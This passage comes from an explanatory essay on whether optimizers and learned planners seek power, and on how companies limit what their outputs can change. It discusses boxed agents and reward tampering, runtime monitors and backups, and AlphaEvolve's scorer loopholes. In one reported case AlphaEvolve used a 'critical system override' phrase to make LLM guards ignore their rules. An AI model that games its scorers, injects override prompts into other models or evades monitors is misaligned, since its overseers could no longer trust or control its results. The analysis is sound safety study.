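A solver that returns a complete plan and stops also makes a single choice, but that does not explain why it does not seek power. Suppose a program at the fork must return its whole plan at once. Its four possible plans are left to A, right to B, right to C and right to D. Three of the four begin by going right, so the program still goes right three times in four. If the environment is predictable, it makes no difference whether the program announces its steps all at once or one at a time.

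In this formal sense, even a routing solver seeks power. If a delivery van can finish its round in only one way by going north from the depot but in three ways by going south, the best route will more often start south. Similarly, a chess program protects its queen because a queen is useful in most positions. But these options are only roads and chess moves, and they give neither program any control over the people who use it.

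### What the solver's model leaves out

The delivery model consists of travel times, handover times and the length of the driver's shift. It has no state for whether the solver is running, what the dispatcher thinks of it or what will happen in tomorrow's run, and no action that affects any of these. Suppose two routes take equally long, but one would make the dispatcher less likely to replace the program. The solver gives both the same score, so its search cannot favour one because of that effect.

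Two small additions to the paint plant's model would change this. Suppose the manager stops production at midday on one day in 20, which costs half of that day's £3,100 profit. The loss is £1,550 each time, or £77.50 a day on average. Someone adds these interruptions to the model, along with an option to lock the manager out for £10 a day. The best plan now includes locking the manager out, because this raises expected profit by £67.50 a day.

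The solver is the same program as before. It still returns one plan and stops, and it has no concept of a manager. The modeller had to add both the interruptions and the lock to get this result, because the plan needs the lock to prevent interruptions, and locking the door would only waste £10 if there were none.

A solver can still weaken people's control when its model leaves them out. As Russell's remark about omitted variables implies, it may cut anything that costs money and has no value in its model. An airline's program might remove the hour when two planners' shifts overlap, even though they use that hour to check the next day's rosters. Oversight would suffer, but this would be an ordinary operational failure, because the program would do nothing to stop someone from restoring the hour.

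Anyone can read the list of variables in an exact solver's model. It is much harder to know what is represented in a learned planner, a neural network that has learned to produce plans from examples or from trial and error. If its training data include dispatchers' notes as well as travel times, it may learn something about dispatchers that helps it score well, even though nobody intended it to.

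### An agent in a sealed room

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) tried to remove the incentive to seek power from an agent that can model anything, including its operators. The design is theoretical, because the agent would need far more computing power than anyone could provide. The agent shares a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages on a screen and types in replies and rewards. If the operator presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets no reward for any remaining steps.

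The agent chooses its actions only to maximize its reward in the current episode. It can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving the room. By then the operator has given all the rewards for that episode, so gaining power outside the room could not increase them.

A solver with no variables for the outside world needs no such arrangement. But the boxed agent has to learn that influence outside is useless to it, and Cohen and colleagues describe how it might learn otherwise. The computer stores the rewards in its memory, so an agent might consider tricking the operator into starting a process that later changes the stored numbers. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, past data fit two theories equally well: that the reward is what the operator typed, and that it is what the memory contains. Cohen and colleagues warn that a diagram of cause and effect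 with "nice" properties does not guarantee that the agent will behave nicely.

Their remedy is to penalize world models for the memory they use during an episode. They assume that an accurate model needs more memory if it tracks how outside events affect the reward while the episode is running. The penalty should therefore favour models in which the outside world stands still until the door opens. Under this assumption, they prove that the agent eventually settles on models in which outside interference cannot affect its reward, with probability approaching 1 as the penalty increases. The proof does not cover the agent's behaviour before then.

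Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, offer preliminary evidence for the assumption. For each of ten simple simulated tasks, they found the smallest network that performed better than average. A task with two state variables needed a network 20 neurons wide, while two tasks with 24 variables needed widths of 400 and 1,600. Larger environments seem to need larger models, but this is far from showing that a model of a room and the world outside needs more memory than a model of the room alone.

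The design suggests that each plan from a learned planner should be scored before anyone carries it out. For example, a company could train a routing network on simulated journey times instead of its vans' actual times. Influencing drivers or customers would then not improve the network's score. But this would make another danger more likely, because the company would lose the information that real journeys provide and the network would learn to exploit any errors in the simulator.

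### What an optimizer would need in order to seek power

In an essay from a series on the alignment problem, Carlsmith lists conditions for an AI system to seek power in the way people worry about. Some concern its ability to plan and others its motivation. The last condition is that seeking power must be a better choice overall than the system's other options.

| Condition | Routing solver | Learned planner |
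|---|---|---|
| Compares plans using some criterion | Yes | Probably, though perhaps not by explicit search |
| Follows a plan through over time | No, it stops after returning the plan | Only if it keeps running |
| Considers plans for gaining power | No, its model cannot express them | Hard to tell |
| Aims at results in the real world | Only at costs in its model | Possibly, if training rewarded real results |
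| Looks far enough ahead to use the power | No further than one shift | Depends on its training |
| Gains more by seeking power than by not doing so | The choice does not arise | Depends on its alternatives |

A system also has to plan far enough ahead for seeking power to be useful. Carlsmith gives the example of a system with ten minutes to finish a programming task. Extra computers might help, but the system may not have time to break into any. A planner for one day's deliveries has a similar lack of time, but one that manages a company's growth over five years does not.

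To explain the last condition, Carlsmith describes an employee who could try to steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system, with a 50% chance of success. Whether this is rational depends on how useful the money would be, but also on how much she likes her job, objects to lying and stealing, and fears getting caught. The paint plant's solver locks the door because its model includes no such considerations. If the model included a 5% chance that the owner would discover the lock and close the plant for a day, locking the door would have an expected cost of £155 a day, and the best plan would leave it open.

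Carlsmith expects AI systems that do long, complicated tasks to meet the conditions on planning and motivation by default, and believes existing AI agents already meet many of them. He is less sure about the overall incentive. He also thinks systems that fail some of the conditions, for instance because they consider only short periods, could do a great deal of useful work. Most narrow operational planning seems to be work of this kind. A company has little reason to want a van-routing program with goals that extend over the next decade, although a learned planner might acquire long-term goals its designers did not intend.

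### Choosing one answer or steering a process

Some solvers run much more often than once a month. PJM's dispatch program runs every five minutes, and each run starts from a grid that earlier runs have shaped.

Demski's *Selection vs Control* distinguishes two kinds of optimization. In selection, an optimizer can try any number of candidates, and only the final answer matters. In control, the optimizer has a single path through the world, and each action has real effects and changes what it can do next. Demski's examples of controllers include a thermostat and a heat-seeking missile.

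Selection and control often occur together. A chess program plays one real game, in which it can't take back a move, but it picks each move by searching through many imagined continuations. PJM's dispatch is similar. Each run selects the cheapest set of generator outputs in its model, and the series of runs steers the real grid. Even a solver involves some control. Branch and bound has to decide which branch to explore next, and a bad decision wastes computing time that it can't get back.

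Demski says he is still somewhat confused about the distinction, and suggests that it may separate two kinds of analysis rather than two kinds of system. Either way, the distinction doesn't settle whether a system seeks power. A thermostat is a controller but has no incentive to seek power, and the program that locked out the paint plant's manager was only selecting a plan. For dispatch, the time horizon matters more. Each run covers only about the next ten minutes, so no run scores better by making later runs easier or by keeping the program in use. That could change if something else optimized across the runs.

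### Incentives across repeated runs

Companies do compare results over time. Suppose each depot of a delivery company has 100 customers, 80 in town who cost £2 each to serve and 20 in villages who cost £6 each, so the average cost is £2.80. Each depot uses an exact solver with slightly different settings, and one depot's settings always put the villages last. After a few months, half of its village customers have cancelled, and its average cost has fallen to £2.44. Head office sees that this depot is the cheapest and copies its settings to all the others.

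None of the solvers had a variable for cancellations. Each found the best route for its own day, and the settings that had driven customers away scored higher in the company's comparison.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied this effect in learning systems. They call an incentive hidden if the learner does not act on it. In one test, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point in the current round but raises it by a full point in the next. Always cooperating averages zero points a round, and always defecting averages minus a half. The researchers set the agent to maximize only its score in the current round, so it should always defect. Cooperation would show that it had started giving up points now to gain more later.

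Ordinary learners almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop that trained many learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often cooperated, even though each still learned only from its current reward. Learners that had happened to cooperate scored better, so the outer loop copied them.

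Q-learning, a standard method, sometimes failed even without an outer loop. In three runs out of five, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. It seldom changed its behaviour, so when it cooperated, it had usually cooperated the step before, which made rewards higher. As a result, it overestimated the value of cooperating.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service whose recommendations change what users like and which users stay. With the outer loop, the service's predictions improved faster, but its users' interests also changed faster and further. The experiment shows that an outer loop can make a system exploit its influence on users more. It does not show how strong that influence is in reality, because the researchers built it into the simulation.

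They tried to fix this by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that each learner's investment benefited the next learner to use that copy. This worked well in the simple tests, except in some runs with small populations and frequent copying, but it did not work well in the news simulation. The delivery company could similarly rotate its settings among depots, though the news result is a reason not to rely on this.

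The behaviours an outer loop can produce depend on what it can adjust. A routing solver might have a dozen settings, such as the penalty for a left turn. Tuning them could produce a flaw like neglecting villages, but it is hard to see how any combination could amount to a strategy for keeping the program in use. A learned planner may have millions of adjustable numbers. If a company retrains it on each month's results and keeps whichever version managers rate highest, this process will favour versions that influence the ratings as well as versions that plan well. That is true even if nobody intends it and each version plans only one day at a time.

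### When other people carry out the plan

A plan can also be harmful when the solver that produced it has no motive and stops running once the plan is finished. Suppose the paint plant's model included the regional pigment market. The most profitable plan might be to buy every sack of pigment for a month, wait for the rival plant to close and then raise prices. The rival's workers would lose their jobs, even though the solver would gain nothing and would have stopped running by then. The manager would gain the power and would be to blame.

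The order of a van's stops can't contain a scheme to gain power. If a driver follows a bad route, parcels arrive late or the van meets a bridge too low for it. A learned planner that advises on purchasing, hiring and prices could return a much more dangerous plan, and people might not understand the plan well enough to notice the danger.

People can refuse to follow a plan, so it matters whether the optimizer gains by persuading them. Drexler argues that an adviser optimized for results has a reason to manipulate its clients' decisions, but one optimized for results given that the clients follow its advice does not. Suppose one route would save £20 but drivers follow it half the time, and another would save £15 and drivers follow it nine times in ten. If the company scores its program on actual savings, the second route wins, averaging £13.50 against £10. That choice is sensible, but the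 same scoring would reward a program for exaggerating the savings shown to drivers. If the company scores each route as if drivers always followed it, the first route wins and exaggeration gains nothing.

An exact solver normally works in the second way, because its model is built on the assumption that people will carry out the plan. Drexler warns that competition may still favour AI systems whose messages are appealing for the wrong reasons. For instance, a software supplier might keep retraining a learned planner on whether customers renew their contracts.

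The boxed agent has the same weakness, since its operator rewards answers that seem convincing. Cohen and colleagues do not consider this dangerous, because people can find the mistakes and improve their questions by trial and error. They also argue that the agent could not extract rewards by threatening harm outside the room, because the operator could defeat any threat by leaving and doing nothing. That defense seems right for threats, which the operator would recognize. It seems weaker against a persuasive plan with a hidden flaw, which might do irreversible harm the first time people carry one out.

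### How much the theorems show about real systems

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) doubts that results like Turner and colleagues' support the larger fear that AI will disempower humanity. He points out that keeping options open or avoiding shutdown falls far short of taking over the world. Very few people rob banks, even though most find money useful for nearly all their goals.

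He also objects to counting reward functions. Designers do not pick a reward function by shuffling numbers among states, so the share of shuffles that favour a behaviour is weak evidence of what a real system will do. Someone who meets an old lady in the street could help her, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most shuffles of the moral values of these actions would favour harming her, but that is no reason to expect a decent person to harm her.

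The count also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. In the fork example, suppose end state A, in which the program is switched off, is replaced with five end states in which the program sits idle, differing only in an unimportant detail. Five of the eight end states are now on the left, so if all eight rewards are independent, going left is the best choice five times in eight. Idleness is the best choice more often than before, although nothing important has changed.

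Thorstad poses a dilemma using a larger version of this, which he calls Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would see that all the idle states are much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour. If the agent would not see this, designers could keep it harmless by offering it enough idle states. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate the objection to counting, acknowledging that designers usually try to specify good rewards but adding that this may be difficult.

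His criticism does not affect the case for trusting a routing solver, because that case depends on what the model leaves out. It would be just as strong if the theorems described real systems perfectly.

Thorstad removes one reason to expect a learned planner to seek power, but gives no reason to rule it out. The paint plant example did not depend on counting reward functions. The plan locked the door because its profit depended on the manager not interfering, and the model included a cheap way to prevent interference. A company could check whether a learned planner has a similar tendency by giving it an option like the lock and seeing whether its plans use it. If they don't, that would be reassuring, but only about situations like the ones tested.

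## What the optimizer's output can change

A company that cannot be sure what a planner has learned can still restrict what the planner's output changes. Actuation scope means what the output can change, how fast, and whether anyone can undo it. A narrow scope limits the damage from a wrong optimum whatever its cause, from a forgotten mixer wash to a motive nobody intended.

The damage from a bad output is roughly the harm it does per minute times the minutes until someone stops it, minus whatever people can repair afterwards. A monthly crew roster may be terrible, but crews don't start flying it for weeks, so a planner has time to discard it.

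| Form of output | Speed | Reach | Can people undo it? | Who can stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plan that a person approves | Hours to weeks | Whatever the plan covers | Yes, until work starts | The person approving it |
| Settings within fixed limits | Minutes | One plant or building | Usually, if they act before equipment overheats | Operators or the local control system |
| Direct control with a backup | Often under a second | One physical system | Often not, once it crosses a limit | An automatic monitor |
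| Open-ended action through software | Often under a second | Anything the connection reaches | Often not, because others have already reacted | Whoever can cut the connection |

These categories overlap, and companies tend to move a system down the table as they come to trust it.

### Cooling Google's data centres

In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a program that recommended settings for data-centre cooling. Operators checked each recommendation and carried it out by hand. They learned some better practices from the program, such as spreading the load over more equipment, but they found the manual work too laborious and asked whether they could have the savings without it.

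*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the next version, which controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. The program then chose, from the combinations that met its safety constraints, the one with the lowest predicted energy use.

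The program had eight safeguards. Before any setting took effect, the program discarded actions whose results it could not predict confidently, and the data centre's own control system checked the chosen action against a separate list of constraints. While the program ran, it stayed in constant contact with the plant, and a monitor checked for violations. If there was a violation, the system switched automatically to a neutral state, with a smooth handover to prevent sudden jumps. The old rule-based controls remained available as a backup, and operators could override the program at any time.

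The two lists of constraints protect against a fault in the program, but not against a hazard that is missing from both. Such an omission is more likely if the same people wrote both lists.

Cooling was 12% more efficient than the historical baseline at launch and about 30% more efficient nine months later. Google had kept the program within a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for reliability, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. A good record within narrow limits is a reason to try slightly wider ones, but it is weaker evidence of how the program will behave in the wider range.

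### Two commercial buildings

Google and DeepMind then tried a similar program outside data centres, with the equipment maker Trane. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports live trials at a university and at a complex containing shops, flats and a clinic. The program learned from the results of its own actions, which is called reinforcement learning, and controlled 12 settings, including water temperatures and the number of pumps running.

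The program had to respect 59 constraints on the settings and 24 on later sensor readings. It could guarantee the 59, because they concerned only its own output. For example, it could never choose a chiller water temperature setting outside 40–52°F. Sensor readings an hour later depended on the weather and the building, so the 24 constraints on them held only if the program's predictions were right.

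Every five minutes the program generated up to 100,000 permitted combinations and discarded any that it predicted would break a constraint on the readings. About 95% of the time it then chose the combination with the best score, and otherwise it tried a promising alternative to learn more. Ten neural networks made each prediction, and the program lowered the scores of combinations on which they disagreed. This is a sensible defence against the optimizer's curse, because the networks will usually disagree about a combination that looks good only because of one network's error.

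An operator had to flip a switch before the building would accept the program's commands. Control went back to the building's ordinary rules if the program broke a constraint by too much, if it failed to produce an action, or if either company became uneasy. Someone at Trane then had to flip the switch again by hand before the program could resume control.

The program and the ordinary rules ran on alternate days for three months at each site. The program used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the commercial complex. It met the constraints on readings about as often as the ordinary rules did.

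Many of the problems came from the constraints. Facility managers could easily recognize a bad situation but had never had to write down every rule in advance. Some rules conflicted, leaving the program with no permitted action, and others were so tight that the ordinary controls broke them too. The sensors also drifted, stuck or reported in the wrong units.

A subtler fault of the early networks was that their predictions did not depend on the settings. The old rules had hardly ever varied the settings, so a network could predict energy use well from the weather and the load alone. Its predictions were accurate but useless for choosing an action. Luo and colleagues found this by checking the networks against a few dozen relationships that engineers already knew, such as the extra energy a second chiller uses when demand is low.

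### Newer systems

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes these trials as two field experiments rather than a broad rollout. There is little published evidence of wider use. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites an earlier review in which only 11% of studies of such controllers had used a real building. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployments.

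One of the newest systems, described in *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026), is a learned controller for hotel cooling valves that does not yet operate them. It runs on 104 units in shadow mode, logging what it would have done while the existing controls operate the valves. This is very safe, but it can't show that the new controller is better, because the rooms respond only to the old one.

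If the hotel does hand over control, a fixed rule that the network cannot learn to change will stop any valve from moving more than ten percentage points every five minutes. A valve would therefore take at least 50 minutes to go from fully open to shut, which gives staff time to notice a mistake but does not correct it. Ali and colleagues had to deal with one likely mistake separately, by giving the controller no reward for using less energy than its target. With such a reward, a closed valve would have scored well while the rooms became uncomfortable, and the rate limit would only have delayed the discomfort by an hour.

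### A backup that acts in time

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out during a hard turn over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then took over, levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this rescue to introduce a three-part design. A main controller, here the pilot, does the job as well as it can. A simple backup controller only keeps the system safe, and a monitor determines when the backup should take over.

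Engineers prove that the backup can keep the system safe from any state in a certain set, the recoverable states, and that the monitor switches to the backup before the system leaves that set. They prove nothing about the main controller, so it can be a person or an enormous neural network, and a company can replace it without redoing the proof. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and Smolka, 2022) applied the design to a small power grid with a neural network as its main controller. The grid stayed safe even when the researchers attacked the neural network.

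Some states satisfy the constraints but make a later violation unavoidable. A car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles an hour has not yet crashed, but no brakes can stop it in time. A monitor that switched only after a violation would always switch too late to prevent it.

Suppose the paint plant has a 1,000-litre solvent tank that fills at up to 10 litres a second. The backup controller does nothing except close the inlet valve. This reduces the flow by half a litre per second every second, so closing takes 20 seconds from full flow. From a flow of $q$ it takes $2q$ seconds, with an average flow of $q/2$, and another $q^2$ litres enter the tank. If the tank holds $x$ litres, the state is recoverable when

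$$x + q^2 \le 1{,}000$$

The monitor checks every five seconds, and up to $5q$ litres can enter before the next check, where $q$ is now the highest flow the main controller could use in that time. The monitor therefore leaves the main controller in charge only if

$$x + 5q + q^2 \le 1{,}000$$

| Highest flow, litres per second | Enters before the next check | Enters while the valve closes | Level above which the backup takes over |
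|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 litres | 100 litres | 850 litres |
| 5 | 25 litres | 25 litres | 950 litres |
| 2 | 10 litres | 4 litres | 986 litres |

*Collaborative Verification-Driven Engineering of Hybrid Systems* (2014) uses a simpler tank and limits its flow to the free space divided by the time until the next decision. That rule is correct if the flow can stop at once. With this valve, the rule would allow full flow at 950 litres. The tank would be exactly full five seconds later, and another 100 litres would spill while the valve closed.

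*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the general method of shrinking the recoverable set by the furthest the system can move in one time step. This reduces performance because the main controller has less space to operate in. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, recover some of that space for mobile robots by calculating the safe region for the robot's current circumstances instead of using one region for all circumstances. The monitor can also act earlier. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, describe a version that gives the main controller a list of safe actions to choose from.

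### What the backup depends on

A hard optimizer makes heavy use of whatever its constraints allow. If the plant earns more by keeping the tank full, an optimizing main controller will fill it at full speed to 850 litres every day. If rust then doubles the time the valve takes to close, in the worst case the tank holds 900 litres when the valve starts to move, another 200 enter, and 100 litres of solvent spill onto the floor. An operator who always stopped at 700 litres might have gone years without a spill. The manager can guard against a slow valve by assuming one from the start, but the backup would then have to take over at 750 litres.

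The monitor and the backup also have to keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee fails if a fault in the operating system crashes either of them, so a backup that shares a computer with the main controller may fail along with it.

Some domains have no good backup. A car can stop and an aircraft can circle, but a power grid has to meet demand every second, which is partly why operators keep it in states that can survive the loss of any one component. Dalrymple wanted every system in his programme to have a backup that would perform less well but be provably safe in a wider range of situations. For an airline, that might be a thin timetable with many spare crews, which would be safe to operate but would still strand thousands of passengers on the day the airline switched to it.

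The proof makes no assumption about what the main controller is trying to do, so it covers even a hostile optimizer that resists human control. But it requires everything the main controller does to pass through the monitor. The cooling program in the trials with Trane came close to meeting this requirement, since none of its 12 settings could affect the operator's switch. A program that can run commands on a company's computers might be able to change the monitor itself.

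### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Software that acts quickly and widely can do enormous harm even when it isn't optimizing anything. Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. One of its programs split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. On 1 August 2012, this program turned 212 orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million.

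The US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), explains the cause. A technician had copied new code to only seven of eight servers. On the eighth, the new orders activated old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That code did not optimize anything, and it no longer had a working count of the shares it had bought or sold, so it kept sending orders long after it had filled the original ones.

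Knight had limits, but they were not connected to the program. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million. Knight ended up with positions worth $6.65 billion, so at the average pace it would have passed that limit within about a second. The risk monitor showed the growing positions but not the limits, and it could not block an order. Before the market opened, the firm's computers had sent staff 97 e-mails about the error, but these weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them.

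Knight's staff could intervene while the program was still trading, but they made things worse. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which activated the old code on those servers too. Knight had no written procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. It also couldn't simply undo the trades. For 37 stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades during those 45 minutes while the price moved by over 10%, and other investors had bought and sold at those prices.

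The program could only trade shares, so its reach was narrower than that of many AI agents. It still did more damage in an hour than a bad delivery route ever could, because it had no automatic limit on the number of orders. An automatic stop at $2 million would probably have prevented nearly all of the loss, even if no one had known about the old code.

### Limits depend on the world too

A limit on an optimizer's actions is easier to trust than a prediction of everything it might do, but the limit still rests on assumptions about the world. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls the year before and concluded that they met the regulator's rule. The staff had checked that the existing controls worked, but had not asked what would happen if the order program malfunctioned.

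In the cooling trials with Trane, the optimizer came to rely on such an assumption. Water in a shared pipe had to stay at or below 45°F, and the chillers' sensors read two degrees higher than the one in the pipe. The program learned to set the chillers to 47°F, so that the sensor in the pipe read exactly 45°F. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, and it was one if the sensor in the pipe was accurate. If that sensor was reading two degrees low, the water was at 47°F, and the program was breaking the limit while every check showed that the limit was met.

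The same can happen to the boundary around a whole system. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the AI company Anthropic reported that test systems thought to be isolated were connected to the internet. Staff can check an assumption like this directly, as the paint plant's manager can time the valve, but they have to check again whenever someone changes the equipment or its configuration.

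## What changes when the optimizer is a general AI model

Most of the optimizers described so far do a single job. A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, can write a crew roster, a program that computes rosters, or an e-mail asking a pilot to work on Sunday. Some of the arguments for trusting exact solvers still apply when the optimizer is an LLM, starting with the one about speed.

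### A faster solver finds the same plan

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released an algorithm, found by AI, that settles an old question about linear programs. Huiberts explains the background in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. Earlier methods had a guaranteed limit on running time that depended on the number of variables and constraints and on the number of digits in the problem's numbers. The new algorithm is strongly polynomial, which means the limit on its arithmetic steps does not depend on the number of digits. If the paint plant's manager timed a batch of white at 40.0017 minutes instead of 40, the older limit would rise but the new one would stay the same.

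Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* that OpenAI's papers that day also disproved the conjecture that a fairly short path of edges connects any two corners of a feasible set. The simplex method, a standard way of solving linear programs, walks along such edges, so its textbook form cannot always be fast. Huiberts expects little practical effect. The smallest example in the proof has about $10^{10^{19}}$ dimensions, and real solvers differ from the textbook method, for instance by shifting the constraints slightly.

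Neither result changes which plan scores highest, and a solver that has already closed the optimality gap can't find a higher-scoring one. Ties are a small exception, because a new algorithm may return a different top-scoring plan.

A general AI model can still add something in three ways: by working on problems that solvers have not finished, by writing the optimization model, and by acting outside the optimization model.

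### Better answers to unfinished problems

Google's Borg system decides which machine in a data centre runs each computing job. It has to place each job without knowing which jobs will come next, so it can't compute the best arrangement in advance. A bad placement leaves capacity unusable, for example when a machine has plenty of processor time left but no memory for another job.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a better rule for choosing machines. It uses LLMs to rewrite programs, runs and scores each new version automatically, and bases the next round on the best ones. The white paper *AlphaEvolve* prints the rule in full:

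$$\text{score} = -\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

Here $c$ is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and $m$ is the share of its free memory. Borg ranks the machine with the highest score first. Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 GB of memory. On a machine with 4 cores and 16 GB free, both shares are one half and the score is −3. On a machine with 20 cores and 10 GB free, the score is about −9. The second machine ranks lower because the job would leave it with 18 idle cores but only 2 GB of free memory.

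Google tested the rule in a simulator built from past workloads, then on recent workloads that the search had not used. After the company introduced it everywhere, the rule recovered a measured average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. According to Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), it had been in use for over a year by May 2025.

Two other features made the rule safe to try. It only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job, so a bad rule could waste capacity but could not put a job on a machine that can't run it. It is also short enough that an engineer can quickly see it has no term for heat or for how often machines fail, and can ask whether another part of Borg handles them. Google chose it over a neural network partly because people can understand and debug it.

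The checks were different for some heavily optimized code that Google uses to run AI models. *AlphaEvolve* reports that the system tested each change on random inputs during the search, and that experts later confirmed the final version was correct for all possible inputs. The main part of the code ran 32% faster.

More recent uses are closer to the domains in this dispute. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update on the system, reports a 10.4% improvement in routing efficiency at the logistics company FM Logistic over routes that were already heavily optimized. It also describes a neural network for the full power-flow equations, which include the voltages that ordinary dispatch leaves out. AlphaEvolve raised the share of cases in which the network found a feasible solution from 14% to over 88%. A grid operator would still need a separate check to catch the cases where the network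 fails.

LLMs can also write good algorithms without an evolutionary search. Baek (2026), in *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, gave models a single prompt describing a type of problem in inventory control, queueing or choosing which products to offer. In the harder version, the model had to return a finished algorithm before seeing the test cases. The strongest model, gpt-5.6-sol, matched or beat the best existing method on almost all of them.

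For problems like these, the argument from maximal search pressure no longer applies. If a company's old routes were 10% worse than the best possible, its years of experience with them are weaker evidence of what happens at the optimum. The new routes may rely on errors in the travel times that the old program never found, so the company may have to check those times again whenever the search improves.

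### Loopholes in scoring programs

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes in the scoring program instead of solving the problem. The researchers tried the system on 67 math problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved the best known result on 23 and matched it on 36.

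One task was to find a convex polygon in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. The mathematician Terence Tao, who worked on the study, describes the attempt in a blog post, *math discovery at scale*. The first scoring program accepted distances as equal if they differed by less than a tiny tolerance. AlphaEvolve placed many of the corners in almost the same spot, so that the differences fell within the tolerance.

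The team changed the score so that crowding the corners together no longer helped. They scaled every polygon to the same width and divided its error by the square of its shortest side. Shrinking a side to a thousandth of the width then multiplied the error by a million. With this score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every corner had three others at the same distance from it, but never four.

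Other fixes also assumed the worst about anything uncertain. The moving sofa problem asks for the largest flat shape that can turn a corner in a corridor. A program that checks the sofa only at certain moments will miss a sofa that cuts through the wall between those moments. The team therefore counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. AlphaEvolve then found a sofa within 0.02% of the largest possible area. For a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, the team required every contact to lie inside a fixed cube, because rounding errors far away could make nearly parallel cylinders appear to touch.

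These are ordinary cases of Goodhart's law, similar to a solver exploiting a forgotten mixer-wash constraint. Two further experiments went beyond that because an LLM was part of the scoring. In one, AlphaEvolve had to write programs that identify a hidden mathematical function by questioning a cheap LLM that had the answer but was instructed never to reveal it. Eventually, the programs phrased their questions in a way that made the LLM output the formula. The researchers then restricted the LLM to answering "yes" or "no", which worked better, although its answers were often wrong.

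The other experiment was a logic puzzle in which cheap LLMs played guards who lie or tell the truth according to fixed rules. AlphaEvolve quickly found a perfect strategy, worth $110 a game, but it earned only $83 on average because the guards misunderstood complicated questions. AlphaEvolve then began rephrasing the questions. In one version, which got a perfect score, it declared "a critical system override" and told the guard to ignore its rules and tell the truth. Readers quoted that question under Tao's post.

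A company might use an LLM to judge whether a delivery plan is reasonable. The optimizer would then search for both good routes and wording that the judge accepts. An exact checker that adds up travel times doesn't have this weakness, because it doesn't read explanations.

It also helped that the mathematicians could look at a polygon and see that something was wrong. A loophole is harder to spot in a roster with 5,000 crew members. Even in mathematics, designing a scoring program without loopholes took considerable human effort, according to Tao.

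### When AI writes the optimization model

A company that lacks specialists can describe its problem in plain language and have an LLM write the variables, constraints and objective for an exact solver. The solver finds the optimum for the formulation it is given, so any mistake is likely to be in the formulation.

*OptArgus* (2026), a system for detecting such mistakes, sorts them into many types. Some would produce obvious nonsense in the paint plant, such as allowing fractions of a batch when batches must be whole. Others are subtler. An AI model may confuse the amount of a resource with whether it is available at the right time, so a plant with enough worker-hours for the week may have no workers on Tuesday morning. It may also leave out constraints that people rarely mention because they seem obvious.

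In an example from *Opt-Verifier* (2026), an LLM at first missed flow balance, the rule that goods leaving a place must have come from somewhere. Without this rule, the cheapest plan could ship goods from the depot nearest each customer, even if nothing had ever arrived there. *Opt-Verifier* reports that LLMs can find errors in the code that calls the solver but can hardly find them in the optimization model. Existing tools usually look for mistakes only when the code fails to run, and code with a missing constraint still runs.

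*Peering Inside the Black Box* (2025) proposes two measures that separate omissions from inventions:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct constraints written}}{\text{all constraints written}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{correct constraints written}}{\text{all constraints needed}}$$

If an LLM wrote the paint plant's limits on mixer time and pigment but omitted the 20-minute wash, its precision would be 100% and its recall 67%. Low recall is especially dangerous with a hard optimizer because omitting a constraint enlarges the feasible set, which can raise the best score but never lower it.

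| What the paint plant's model omits | Best plan in the model | Profit in the model | What happens in the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 white | £3,000 | The plan works |
| The wash between colours | 3 white, 4 red | £3,100 | The day overruns by 20 minutes |
| The pigment limit | 8 red | £3,200 | The plant is 4 sacks short |
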